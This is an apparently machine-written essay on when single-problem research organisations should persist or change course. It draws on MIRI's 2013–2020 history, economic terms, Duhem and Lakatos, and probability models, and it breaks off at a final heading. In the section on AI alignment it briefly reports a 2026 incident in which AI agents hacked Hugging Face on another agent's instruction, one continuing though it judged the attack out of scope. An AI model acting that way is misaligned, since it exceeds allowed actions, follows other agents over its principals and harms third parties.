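# When research organisations should persist with a core agenda and when they should change course

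## The decision and the terms it needs

Some research organisations exist to solve a single problem. Their founders pick the problem and an approach to it, hire people who suit that approach, and raise money from donors who want the problem solved. The problem and the approach are the organisation's core agenda. After years without a solution, the people in charge may come to think they will probably fail. They then have to decide whether to carry on and, if they stop, what to do with the staff, the money and whatever they have learned.

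Research organisations in any science can face this decision. In research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, and the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have both publicly explained why they changed course. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a current example of an organisation that works on one problem. Its researchers, who come from cryptography and other fields, want to make superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe by design, with guarantees that engineers can analyse before anyone switches a system on.

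### AI alignment and two approaches to it

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a failure from July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents set about hacking Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, after another AI agent, not a human, gave them that goal. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes the written reasoning of one agent, which judged the attack to be outside its intended scope but continued because its peers were doing the same.

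Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, goals and reasoning are. Its practitioners hope the answers will help align advanced AI. One of its topics is embedded agency, which *Expert Survey* (2025) describes as the study of how an agent can reason about itself and its environment as parts of one system. The essay *Agent foundations* compares the field to computer science, whose findings about computation hold whatever the computer is made of.

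Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts, which form during training rather than being written by a programmer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two approaches. Researchers can divide the network into components and ask what each one does, or start from a concept the network might use and look for components that match it.

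Work of this sort can produce sound results for years without producing a solution. One example is a theorem that Levine retells. Two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other although both would gain from cooperating. Each can read the other's source code, and each follows the rule "cooperate if and only if I can prove that the other cooperates". The programs cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. If a proof of mutual cooperation existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, and standard arithmetic is strong enough to verify that conditional statement. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, then implies that such a proof exists. The theorem about the two programs is surprising and correct, and Levine calls it a proof of concept. The original programs search through proofs of unlimited length, which no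 real machine can do. A later version stops at a fixed length and works if that length is large enough, but in September 2026 Levine still listed how large it must be as an open problem. Someone who runs an institute on results like these has real achievements to show donors but no simple way to tell how much work remains.

Großmann doubts that alignment can ever be fully solved, because people's intentions differ and change, partly under the influence of AI itself, and because no general procedure can certify that a complex system will behave as intended in every situation it may meet. Großmann grants that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. The mathematical results behind the claim about certification concern the worst case, in which someone hands over an arbitrary system for checking, so they leave room for RESI's plan to design systems that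 can feasibly be checked. The argument still matters when judging an agenda, because an organisation that has promised to solve alignment once and for all may have set itself an impossible target, whereas it could finish the work if it had promised a particular guarantee for a particular kind of system.

### More choices than staying or leaving

It is natural to put the decision as "stay or leave". That hides at least four different courses:

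1. Keep the problem and change the method. MIRI did this in 2017, when it moved its main effort from agent foundations to a more engineering-heavy kind of alignment research.
2. Keep the problem and the method, but with a smaller team. The rest of the staff go to other work, inside the organisation or outside it.
3. Move to another problem that serves the same mission. MIRI did this in 2023, when it gave priority to policy and public communication.
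4. Close, and let the staff and donors find better uses for their time and money.

The third course makes sense only if an organisation's mission is wider than its agenda. MIRI's mission is wider, since its leaders describe the goal as a good long-term future for humanity and alignment research as one way of serving it. The leaders of a group whose charter names one theorem or technique would have to choose among the other three courses.

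The courses also differ in what the organisation gives up. Changing the method preserves the staff's knowledge of the problem but makes some of their tools useless. Keeping a small team on the agenda uses few resources and makes it possible to return later, provided that those who stay can still make progress. Closing frees all the staff and funding at once, but the leaders then have no say in where the staff go. An organisation can also combine courses. MIRI still supported a small amount of in-house alignment research in late 2025, two years after policy and communication had become its top priority.

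### What a one-problem organisation has at stake

A university department spreads its risk without trying to. Its members work on dozens of problems, so when one professor's approach fails, the others carry on, and the department still has students to teach. A large company can move a research team to a different project and keep paying its salaries from sales. An organisation that works on only one problem has neither protection. It hired its staff and raised its donations to work on that problem, and outsiders know it for that work.

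The donors are the easiest part to put figures on. In the appeal for its first fundraiser in six years, MIRI (2025) said it did not know how many past funders would also support its communications and governance work. It later reported raising $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million from a matching grant, a little over half its $6 million target. The shortfall does not prove that old supporters left because the work had changed, since MIRI had not run a public appeal for years and had itself called the target ambitious. MIRI could absorb the shortfall because it had expected to end 2025 with $10 million in reserves even if it raised nothing. The appeal brought that to $13.4 million, enough for about twenty months at its projected spending of $8 million a year. An organisation with three months of reserves could not have taken the same risk, even with good reasons to change course.

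Reputation is harder to measure, and it affects judgement as well as income. The people who understand an unusual approach best have often built their careers on it, and so have the most to lose if it is judged unpromising.

Dropping a project can also mean losing rare skills. If the project uses common techniques, researchers elsewhere can carry on. But if the only dozen people who understand an approach leave for different jobs, the approach may end with the organisation, and a later group would have to revive it from the papers. This gives a specialised organisation a reason for caution that most employers lack, though rare skills are worth preserving only if somebody is likely to need them.

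### The deadline

Alignment research aims to make certain AI systems safe, so a solution that arrives after those systems may be worthless. A proof of a famous mathematical conjecture, by contrast, would still achieve its goal if it came in fifty years' time. Lateness is most worrying for people who expect the first badly aligned superintelligence to do irreversible harm.

In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. A poll from autumn 2023 gives a better idea of the spread. Most of MIRI's researchers estimated when AI would match people across the board, and the median answer was nine years, which points to 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, and one researcher said 52. These guesses come from a single, unusually worried organisation, so they are mainly useful for showing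 how the arithmetic works. Suppose that at the end of 2026 an alignment team expects to need five more years to finish its solution, and that AI companies would need another two to build it into their systems. That makes seven years, but the median forecast leaves about six, so even a correct solution could come too late.

The deadline is partly flexible. MIRI's policy work seeks an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, which would give alignment researchers more time, and MIRI has grown more pessimistic that technical work can succeed without such a delay. Work on a different problem can therefore make work on the original one more valuable. The deadline is also less strict for anyone who shares Großmann's view of AI safety as a continuing task, because on that view there is no single day after which better methods stop being useful.

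### An invented institute and five terms

Comparing these courses requires a few terms, mostly from economics, that are easier to understand with an example. The example here is an invented institute, with invented figures throughout, where twelve researchers have spent seven years on one approach to alignment without finding a solution. If the staff has stayed at twelve the whole time, they have put in 84 researcher-years.

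*Tractability* is how much closer to a solution a given amount of extra work is expected to bring a problem. If doubling the institute's staff to twenty-four would hardly change its chance of success, its problem has low tractability. EA Forum's *Tractability*, from a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives much the same definition and places the term beside importance and neglectedness. The EA Forum also records a version with exact units, which Owen Cotton-Barratt developed in 2014 from an earlier framework of Holden Karnofsky's:

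good done per extra person = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % more resources) × (% more resources / extra person)

The middle factor is tractability. Suppose that each 10% increase in resources would solve another 1% of the institute's problem, and that nobody else works on it. A thirteenth researcher would increase resources by about 8.3% and so solve about 0.83% of the problem. In a field of 1,200 people with the same tractability, one more researcher would solve a hundredth of that. The formula fits a vaccination campaign better than an attempt to prove a theorem, because half a proof may be worth nothing. For research that either succeeds or fails, it makes more sense to read "% of problem solved" as percentage points of probability that someone solves the problem.

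*Opportunity cost* is the value of the best other use of the same people, money and time. If the twelve researchers could instead build tests that catch dangerous AI models, another year on the old approach means giving up a year of work on those tests. Henderson's *Opportunity Cost* gives the example of a student who pays $2,000 in tuition at a college that receives a $5,000 subsidy for the place. The course seems to cost $7,000, but if the student could have earned $15,000 in a job, the full cost is $22,000. Room and board don't count, since someone has to pay for them either way. The institute's rent doesn't count either if it would keep its offices under any plan. The researchers' time does count, but a budget records only their salaries, not the value of the other work they could do.

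*Comparative advantage* means being the party that gives up least by doing a task, which Econlib stresses is different from being the best at it. *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives the example of two people, Carlie and Dave. Carlie would produce 2 units of good in research and 7 in outreach; Dave would produce 1 and 4. If each role has room for only one person, Dave should do the research even though Carlie is better at it, because moving from outreach to research loses 3 units for him and 5 for her. Together they then produce 8 units, rather than the 6 they would produce with the roles swapped. This result depends on coordination. If Dave insists on outreach, Carlie should take the research post and produce 2, because duplicating his work would produce nothing. Organisations face the same difficulty, and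 their own staff may disagree about where the advantage lies. When MIRI put policy and communication first, Lisa Thiergart dissented in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term.

The *counterfactual share* of a result is the part of its value that would not exist without the organisation. If another group would have proved the institute's best theorem a year later, the institute's share is the value of having it a year sooner. 80,000 Hours recommends a similar test for job applicants, based on how much better they would be than the next candidate and what that candidate would do instead. If nobody else pursues an approach, the organisation's share may be close to the whole. This favours staying with the approach, but only in proportion to the chance that it produces a result.

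*Switching cost* is the output lost when researchers move to work that fits their experience less well. If one of the institute's theorists takes up policy analysis and produces half as much in the first year as an experienced analyst would, the missing half is the switching cost. There is good evidence that such costs are large. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate how scientists respond to grants for particular topics, and found that even a small change of direction takes a substantial amount of money. In LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers had estimated that getting a scientist to change their work by 30% would take roughly $4 million in expected funding, more than any of the common NIH grants provides. That sum measures how reluctant scientists are to move, which may reflect attachment to a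 subject as well as lost output. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring output. It found that the impact of new research falls as researchers move further from their earlier work, across fields and career stages.

The closer the deadline, the larger the share of remaining research time lost by changing fields. Suppose all twelve researchers change fields and lose half their output for two years, a total of 12 researcher-years. That is a sixth of the 72 researcher-years they have with six years left, or a third of the 36 they have with three years left. The new work may still justify the loss. Myers found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, whose results may more than make up for the extra expense.

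## Finding out why progress has stalled

Changing course is expensive and may not fix the original fault. If the invented institute's twelve researchers have made no progress because their manager gives them a new task every month, they will make no progress on a different problem either. The leaders therefore need to know why progress is slow before they decide what to do. Four causes are worth separating because each calls for a different response.

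### Four causes and their signs

Progress may have stalled because of poor execution. Suppose the institute planned twenty experiments last year but ran only six, because its software kept breaking and two posts stayed empty. If those six came out as the theory predicted, there is little reason to blame the theory, and the leaders should change the people or the management. They can be more confident that execution is the problem if another group gets further with the same idea.

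If the researchers ran all twenty experiments competently and most of the results contradicted the theory, the theory itself is probably flawed. Better management would speed up the work but wouldn't change the results. Failure on an easy version of the problem is an especially bad sign, because the approach ought to work there if it works anywhere. The leaders should then keep working on the problem but look for another approach.

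A problem can also be harder than anyone thought. In that case the approach works on the parts the researchers try, but each part they solve uncovers several more, and after seven years the end seems as far off as it did after three. Groups with other approaches get stuck as well. The leaders then need a new estimate of the time and money required to decide whether to carry on.

Other groups' failures are weaker evidence that a problem is hard if all the groups made the same mistake. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever devised an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The commenter compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. Those physicists were stuck because they all believed in absolute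 rest, which special relativity eliminated.

Finally, an organisation may have no way to measure its progress. Its leaders can check by separately asking several senior researchers how much closer the past year's work has brought them to a solution. If the answers range from "hardly at all" to "halfway", the organisation needs a measure, such as yearly forecasts that someone scores afterwards. It should build one before it tries to settle anything else, because all the other signs depend on telling success from failure.

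### MIRI from 2013 to 2020

In April 2013 MIRI cut back its public outreach and prioritised mathematical research on what it then called Friendly AI, which later became agent foundations. MIRI (2013) explained that it had a comparative advantage in this research because its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side, while research centres at Oxford and Cambridge had more prestige for outreach. Mathematicians could also take an interest in a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's worries about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, had commented on one draft within hours of it appearing online.

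MIRI tried the new plan cheaply before it hired many people. A first workshop with four participants produced a new probabilistic logic, and MIRI then ran more small workshops at about $5,000 each. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the change led to roughly as much public technical research that year as in all previous years combined. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI reported more confidence in the direction than a year earlier.

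MIRI also tried to measure its progress. It forecast how far it would get in each research area on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), and later scored the result. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) lists these figures:

| Research area | 2015 forecast | 2015 result | 2016 forecast | 2016 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
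| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

MIRI did well in logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. The first concerns the probabilities that a reasoner should give to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted, and the second concerns how an agent can trust a more capable successor whose actions it cannot predict. MIRI did worst in error tolerance, which deals with AI systems that contain mistakes, and value specification, which deals with giving AI systems the right goals. Of the ten forecasts, five were exactly right, three were too high and two were too low. MIRI was scoring its own work, and the scores measured advances within each area rather than the distance left to a solution, but they showed where the agenda was moving and where it was stuck.

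In 2017 MIRI's senior staff reassessed when the world might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. They pointed to growing investment and to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which had beaten the best human players without a conceptual breakthrough. On average, MIRI's researchers thought AGI before 2035 was moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier, but they still saw a medium-to-high probability that it would take longer. MIRI began some exploratory research that year and kept most of it private.

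Agent foundations continued alongside the new work, and MIRI had not concluded that it was failing. The new directions had a practical attraction, however. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only by finding an unusual kind of mathematician, whereas the new work could also use good engineers. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, described three aims:

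- to find a new basis for optimisation, the process by which an AI system improves at a task, that would be easier to understand and align than gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections that trains today's neural networks;
- to work out parts of cognition that people could see and follow as cognition;
- to run experiments on alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had yet put into a computer.

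The staff built software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic. A colleague, Benya Fallenstein, had started a predecessor of this work about three years earlier. Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to end soon.

MIRI judged the new work by "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares conceded that the case that MIRI had achieved any relied mostly on abstract arguments, with little support from working demonstrations. A team can become less confused about a problem and still be far from solving it, so MIRI could not judge how much work remained by how much clearer the problem felt.

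The scoring of agent foundations soon stopped as well. Scott Garrabrant, who led that research, had taken over the forecasts for 2018. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) shows results below his forecast in three of five areas and above it in none. The biggest shortfall was in embedded world-models, the study of how an agent can model a world that contains it, where Garrabrant had forecast a 3 and awarded a 1. MIRI warned that these scores were a poor guide to its overall progress, because it had kept more research private than Garrabrant expected. For the same reason, it made no forecasts for 2019. MIRI did not score the new directions, but described progress on them as steady but "significantly slower than we'd like", and blamed this partly on the usual difficulties of software development.

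Money was not the obstacle. MIRI raised $2.29 million in 2016 and about $5.8 million in 2017, helped by a rise in cryptocurrency prices. In 2018 it raised $5.1 million, 12% less than the year before. Spending rose from $1.75 million in 2016 to $3.75 million in 2018 and about $6 million in 2019, while the research team doubled in two years. MIRI (2019) expected the team to reach twenty by February 2020, planned to spend $6.8 million that year and hoped to add about ten more researchers by the end of 2021.

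In the same appeal, Soares reported "steady progress" that was slower than expected. Soares felt less confused each week, and problems that had seemed unrelated turned out to need the same mathematical tool. Soares was disappointed by how long this groundwork had taken, but expected exciting results on the main obstacles "reasonably soon". The appeal raised about $601,000 of its $1 million goal, according to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020).

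A year later, in the December 2020 update from MIRI (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI expected to have spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year, partly on moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. It had received $4.38 million from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other donors. It estimated its 2021 budget at $6 million to $7.5 million. From 2018 to 2020, MIRI spent about $17 million on the project, agent foundations, recruitment and a new office.

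Some of the researchers left, some tried to rescue the project, and others began different experiments. MIRI moved to policy work only after several more years of looking for a new direction.

### What went wrong at MIRI

Soares did not know why progress had stalled. The December 2020 statement lists three possible causes but does not indicate which applied: mistakes in implementation, the difficulty of the subject and flaws in the underlying theory.

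There is some evidence for poor execution. MIRI had complained of software delays, and many of its staff, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory and thought the project might recover if they corrected mistakes in how they had carried it out. On the other hand, MIRI had doubled the research team, which ought to have helped if the main problem was too few staff. Many researchers also found that they worked better in the rural houses where they spent the pandemic, with faster feedback and more decisive experiments, but these conditions led them to give up on the project rather than revive it. Neither point is conclusive, because new staff take time to become useful and a few good months cannot make up for badly designed software.

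Critics were more willing to blame the approach. In a 2021 comment on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, one complained that MIRI's researchers had followed their own intellectual tastes, dismissed everyone else's work and failed to change course when they noticed they were making no progress. The critic wanted them to try aligning ordinary neural networks, but later described these remarks as impressions and accepted that many of them depended on an unresolved debate about whether such networks can be aligned at all.

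MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most other groups' proposals. If they were right, the subject is very hard. But this was their opinion, formed using the same assumptions that had guided their own plans, so it adds little independent support for that conclusion.

The lack of a good measure is easier to establish, because Soares described it while the work was under way. It cannot have been the only cause, since better measurement would not have made a bad theory good. But it helps explain why MIRI could report steady progress one December and failure the next, and why it could not say afterwards what had gone wrong.

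Soares also argued that because alignment researchers have a deadline, they should drop a project that is slow enough, whatever the cause, for one with a real chance of success. On the forecast used earlier, the invented institute has about six years, and AI companies will need two of them to adopt a solution, which leaves four for research. If the approach needs another ten years at the present pace, new managers would have to make the team two and a half times as fast. If nobody thinks that is possible, there is no point in finding out whether the old managers were to blame. If the approach needs only five more years, a 25% increase in speed would be enough, and finding the cause could save the agenda.

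The argument assumes that there is something better to do. MIRI had not found it by December 2020, and its leaders could say only that trying to rescue the existing agenda would take time away from the search.

### Why a failure can have several explanations

Physicists face the same kind of uncertainty as Soares did at MIRI, and Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of the early twentieth century, explained why. A physicist never derives a prediction from one hypothesis alone, but also relies on other theories, including those that explain how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but the experiment does not show which.

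Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, gave the example of Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. The theory, together with several assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles, implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found the opposite. Most people thought this refuted the projectile theory. Duhem replied that the mistake might lie in the assumptions about attraction and repulsion, and that physicists could probably have built a projectile theory to fit Foucault's result if they had thought it worth the trouble.

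The reasoning has a simple logical form. Let H be the theory behind a project, A the assumption that the staff will carry it out competently, B the assumption that the time allowed is enough, and R the promised result. Then:

(H and A and B) → R

If R does not arrive, it follows only that H, A or B is false. These correspond to Soares's three suspects.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out what is wrong from symptoms that affect the whole body, whereas a watchmaker can take a broken watch apart and inspect each wheel. The leaders of a research organisation are somewhere in between. They cannot observe a theory apart from the people who apply it, but they can change the people and keep the theory, or give the same people an easier problem.

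Suppose the institute's leaders believe that progress has stalled for exactly one of three equally likely reasons: poor execution, a flawed theory, or a problem that is too hard. They give a stalled piece of the research to a fresh, well-run team. They expect the new team to get stuck with a probability of 20% if the old team's execution was the cause, and 80% if either of the other two was. The new team gets stuck. Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each cause according to how likely it made the result, now gives poor execution 11% and the other two 44% each. The leaders have good evidence against poor execution, but they still can't tell whether the theory or the problem is to blame, because the result was equally likely in both cases.

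To tell whether the theory is flawed or the problem is too hard, they need a test whose likely result differs between the two explanations. They could try the theory on a simplified problem that they know has a solution. Suppose the new team has a 25% chance of success if the theory is flawed, and 75% otherwise. If it succeeds, the probability that the real problem is too hard rises to 63%, the probability that the theory is flawed falls to 21%, and the probability of poor execution is 16%. A second trial like the first would have cost as much and left the first two explanations equally likely.

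### Lakatos's test

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge a line of research over time. He disliked the rule that scientists should give up a theory once an experiment contradicts it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he thought this rule would make too much of the history of science look irrational, because so many scientists have kept theories despite contrary evidence.

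In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) assessed whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a hard core of central claims that its members protect, and a belt of secondary assumptions that they can change when something goes wrong. The programme is progressive if these changes lead to successful predictions of new facts, and degenerating if they only explain away one failure after another. Scientists have good reason to leave a degenerating programme when a rival is progressive.

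The test needs some adjustment for MIRI, which mostly produced theorems and concepts rather than predictions about nature. A fair substitute is whether its ideas solved problems they weren't designed for. By that standard, agent foundations looked progressive in 2016. MIRI had forecast a 1 for Vingean reflection and scored a 4. It credited most of its progress there to mathematical methods based on probability and fixed points, which were also changing its work on decision theory. The new directions had some success of this kind too. While working on them, Soares came across a solution to the original version of an agent foundations problem about how an agent can approve of building another agent like itself.

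By 2020 the case was weaker, because the results Soares had expected on the main obstacles had not come. Even so, "degenerating" doesn't quite fit the public accounts, which describe slow work that produced connections between ideas and then ran out of time, rather than researchers patching a theory to protect it from refutation. MIRI's leaders also saw no progressive rival, so on their own view Lakatos's test gave them no reason to join anyone else.

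Paul Feyerabend, another philosopher of science, objected that the test gives scientists no guidance on what to do. PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos* reports that in *Against Method* Feyerabend called Lakatos's method "anarchism in disguise" because it does not require scientists to abandon a degenerating programme for a progressive one. A bad period may always prove temporary, and scientists can be sure only in hindsight. According to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, Lakatos observed that the reworking of a theory is rarely obvious at the time but easy to reconstruct later.

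MIRI's position in December 2019 illustrates the objection. Soares could point to growing clarity over the previous two years, and a sceptic to the lack of a major result. Under Lakatos's test, either could have claimed to be right, and Soares could not have used it to work out how much longer to wait. The test is still useful for deciding what to record each year, such as whether a new idea has solved anything beyond the problem that prompted it.

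### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

A project's failure does not necessarily mean that starting it was a mistake. If an institute gives a project a 10% chance of success and a critic gives it 1%, the institute expects failure with a probability of 90% and the critic with a probability of 99%. A failure therefore favours the critic's estimate by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. Judging whether the institute chose badly requires looking at what its leaders knew beforehand, what they stood to gain and what else they could have done.

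During a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, a MIRI employee wrote that the failed research push had produced essentially nothing but was "absolutely the right bet", because it was an ambitious attempt at a speculative idea that might have turned out to be amazing. The employee presented this as a personal opinion, not MIRI's position, and had an obvious interest in the organisation's reputation. The employee also gave no probabilities or costs, which an outsider would need to check the claim.

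The dates also conflict, since the employee placed the push in 2020 and 2021, while MIRI dates its engineering-heavy research to 2017–2020 and had announced its failure by the end of 2020. The employee may have misremembered the years or been thinking of some later work, so the remark is uncertain evidence about the 2017 project in particular.

The employee added that MIRI's staff are "pretty calibrated" about a project's chance of working, meaning that their stated odds tend to match what happens. The published forecasts partly support this. Those for 2015 and 2016 erred in both directions, as calibrated forecasts should, but every 2018 forecast that missed was too optimistic, and so was Soares's expectation at the end of 2019.

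A decision can also deserve credit for limiting the damage if it fails. A commenter on *What Just Happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, made this point about MIRI, whose plans once included building a safe AI itself. MIRI planned to solve agent foundations first, rather than spend heavily on systems that nobody understood. When this proved too difficult, MIRI had lost time and money but had not created anything dangerous.

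The decision to start in 2017 should be judged separately from the decision to expand in 2019. In 2017 MIRI had a fresh idea, less time than it had thought, and donors willing to pay for an experiment. By December 2019 it had also seen two years of slower progress than expected and no major result, yet it planned to hire ten more people for the research. The second decision is harder to defend, although MIRI announced the failure only twelve months later, while donors were still giving generously.

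## Estimating the chance of success after years without a solution

The invented institute has gone seven years without a solution. To judge whether a few more years are worth funding, its leaders need to estimate how much this lowers the chance of success. Two simple models can be used to calculate that chance from the years of failure. The figures are rough, but working them out shows which facts about the past matter most.

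### A sound approach or a dead end

Suppose the institute's approach is either a dead end or sound, meaning that it will lead to a solution if the staff work on it for long enough. The founders thought the two equally likely, so the initial probability that the approach is sound, p, was 0.5. They also guessed that a sound approach would succeed at a rate, r, of 0.1 a year, which means roughly a 10% chance each year and an average wait of ten years.

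Even a sound approach can go seven years without success. At a constant rate, the chance that it takes longer than t years is e^(−rt), where e is a constant of about 2.718. For the institute this comes to 50%. A dead end is certain to produce nothing. Bayes' rule combines the two:

chance that the approach is sound = p·e^(−rt) / (p·e^(−rt) + 1 − p)

With p = 0.5, r = 0.1 and t = 7, seven years of failure lower the chance that the approach is sound from 50% to 33%. The drop is small because a sound approach had an even chance of taking longer than seven years. The institute would have to fail for 22 years in total before the chance fell to 10%.

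The leaders also need to know how likely a solution is in the next few years. The approach has a 33% chance of being sound, and a sound approach has a 39% chance of succeeding within five years, so the institute's chance of success within five years is 13%. It was 20% when the institute opened. The chance of success within the next two years is 6%. On the forecast used earlier, the institute has about four years left for research and an 11% chance of finishing in that time.

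These results depend on how fast the founders expected a sound approach to work:

| Expected rate if the approach is sound | Chance that it is sound after seven years | Chance of success in the next five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 47% | 4% |
| 10% a year | 33% | 13% |
| 30% a year | 11% | 8% |

Years without a solution give founders more reason to doubt their approach if they expected quick success than if they expected to wait fifty years. Founders who expected to wait that long have hardly any reason to doubt their approach, but they also have little reason to expect a solution within the next decade. Leaders sometimes defend a stalled project by telling donors that it was always going to take decades. If AI is likely to match people within ten years and the solution is needed before then, that timeline is an argument for stopping the project.

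The founders' initial estimate matters even more than the rate. If they had started out 90% sure of the approach, they would now give it a 32% chance of success in the next five years, compared with 2% if they had started out 10% sure. People who found an institute to pursue an idea are seldom neutral about it, so the leaders should also ask several outsiders what probability they would have given at the beginning, and repeat the calculation with their answers.

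### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

The founders may have had no good reason to choose 10% a year rather than 1%. Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to reason about problems whose difficulty people cannot guess even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but anyone can estimate the cost fairly well.

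In this second model, a problem has a fixed difficulty, which is the amount of work needed to solve it. Any less work achieves nothing. Because nobody knows the difficulty, Cotton-Barratt suggests giving equal probability to each order of magnitude it might have, which is called a log-uniform distribution. Suppose the solution will take between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years. The ranges 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000 and 10,000 to 100,000 then each start with a probability of 25%.

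Suppose researchers have spent 100 researcher-years and failed. This rules out totals below 100, and the three remaining ranges each have a probability of one third. Another 50 researcher-years would take the total from 100 to 150, which is 17.6% of the way from 100 to 1,000 on a logarithmic scale. The chance of finding the solution in those 50 researcher-years is therefore 17.6% of a third, or 5.9%.

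If researchers have already spent 1,000 researcher-years, only two ranges remain, with a probability of a half each. But going from 1,000 to 1,050 covers only 2.1% of the next range, so the chance of success is 1.1%. In general, if z is the work already done, w the extra work and y the most that the problem could need:

chance of success = log((z + w) / z) / log(y / z)

| Researcher-years already spent | Chance that 50 more solve the problem |
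|---|---|
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |

Little past effort on a problem is a reason for hope, because nobody has ruled out that the problem is fairly easy, and a small team can still increase the total work on it by a large fraction. After 10,000 researcher-years, easy solutions have been ruled out, and the same team would add little to the total.

The result is less sensitive to the upper limit, which is the hardest number to guess. If the problem could take up to a million researcher-years rather than 100,000, the chance of success after 100 researcher-years without a solution falls from 5.9% to 4.4%. If the limit is 10,000, the chance rises to 8.8%. A leader who can't guess the upper limit can still get a usable estimate from the amount of work already done.

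The institute has spent 84 researcher-years, and its twelve researchers will add 60 in the next five years. If nobody else has tried the approach, the second model gives them an 8% chance of success, compared with 13% in the first. The second model also assumes that the problem has a solution below the limit, but Cotton-Barratt warns that some problems are impossible. If the leaders originally thought there was a 50% chance that their approach could never work, then after 84 researcher-years of failure the chance that it can work is 43%, and the chance of success within five years falls to 3%. The leaders can use 13% as a working figure, but they should check whether they would make the same decision at 3%.

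### Where the models can mislead

Both models assume that the solution is a single event, that the staff would recognise it, and that the work has no value before then. RESI, the institute that wants to make superintelligence safe by design, hopes that its definitions, proofs of what is impossible and partial mechanisms will improve current AI systems along the way. For an organisation like that, the chance of a complete solution understates the value of another five years of work.

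The formulas also leave out what the researchers have seen during those years. A team that can tell nothing is close to ready should put its chance for the next two years below 6%. A team that has just solved three of the five parts of its problem might want to raise the estimate, but Cotton-Barratt points out that a single part may contain nearly all the difficulty. If the team began with the three easiest parts, it may have learned little about the other two.

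The constant rate in the first model suits a problem that needs one good idea, which might come in any year. It doesn't suit a long construction job that can't be finished in its second year but is likely to be finished in its twelfth. The second model doesn't suit such jobs well either. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine against it, but raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would not have brought one to billions of people. Cotton-Barratt describes a similar project, which combines a task of unknown difficulty with 1,000 units of routine work. The chance of finishing is zero until someone has done the routine work, even if few people have tried. In alignment, the routine work would include building a solution into commercial AI systems.

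Cotton-Barratt also considered a Pareto distribution, in which very hard problems are rare but still common enough to matter, and found that the chance of success from one more unit of work is again inversely proportional to the work already done. A commenter on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked why difficulty should follow that pattern, and whether any collection of solved problems showed it. The objection is fair, because the even spread only represents ignorance about how hard a problem is. Anyone who knows something specific about the problem should use that knowledge instead.

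Even so, the model helps to check extreme claims. The EA Forum essay *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* uses the same logarithmic pattern to argue that people are too ready to call one problem a hundred times more tractable than another. For a difference that large, the favoured problem must be unusually easy to make progress on, the returns must depart sharply from the pattern, or the other problem must have no workable plan of attack, as when an approach has reached a dead end. Leaders who think their agenda is hopeless compared with the alternatives should be able to say which of these applies.

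### Few people have tried

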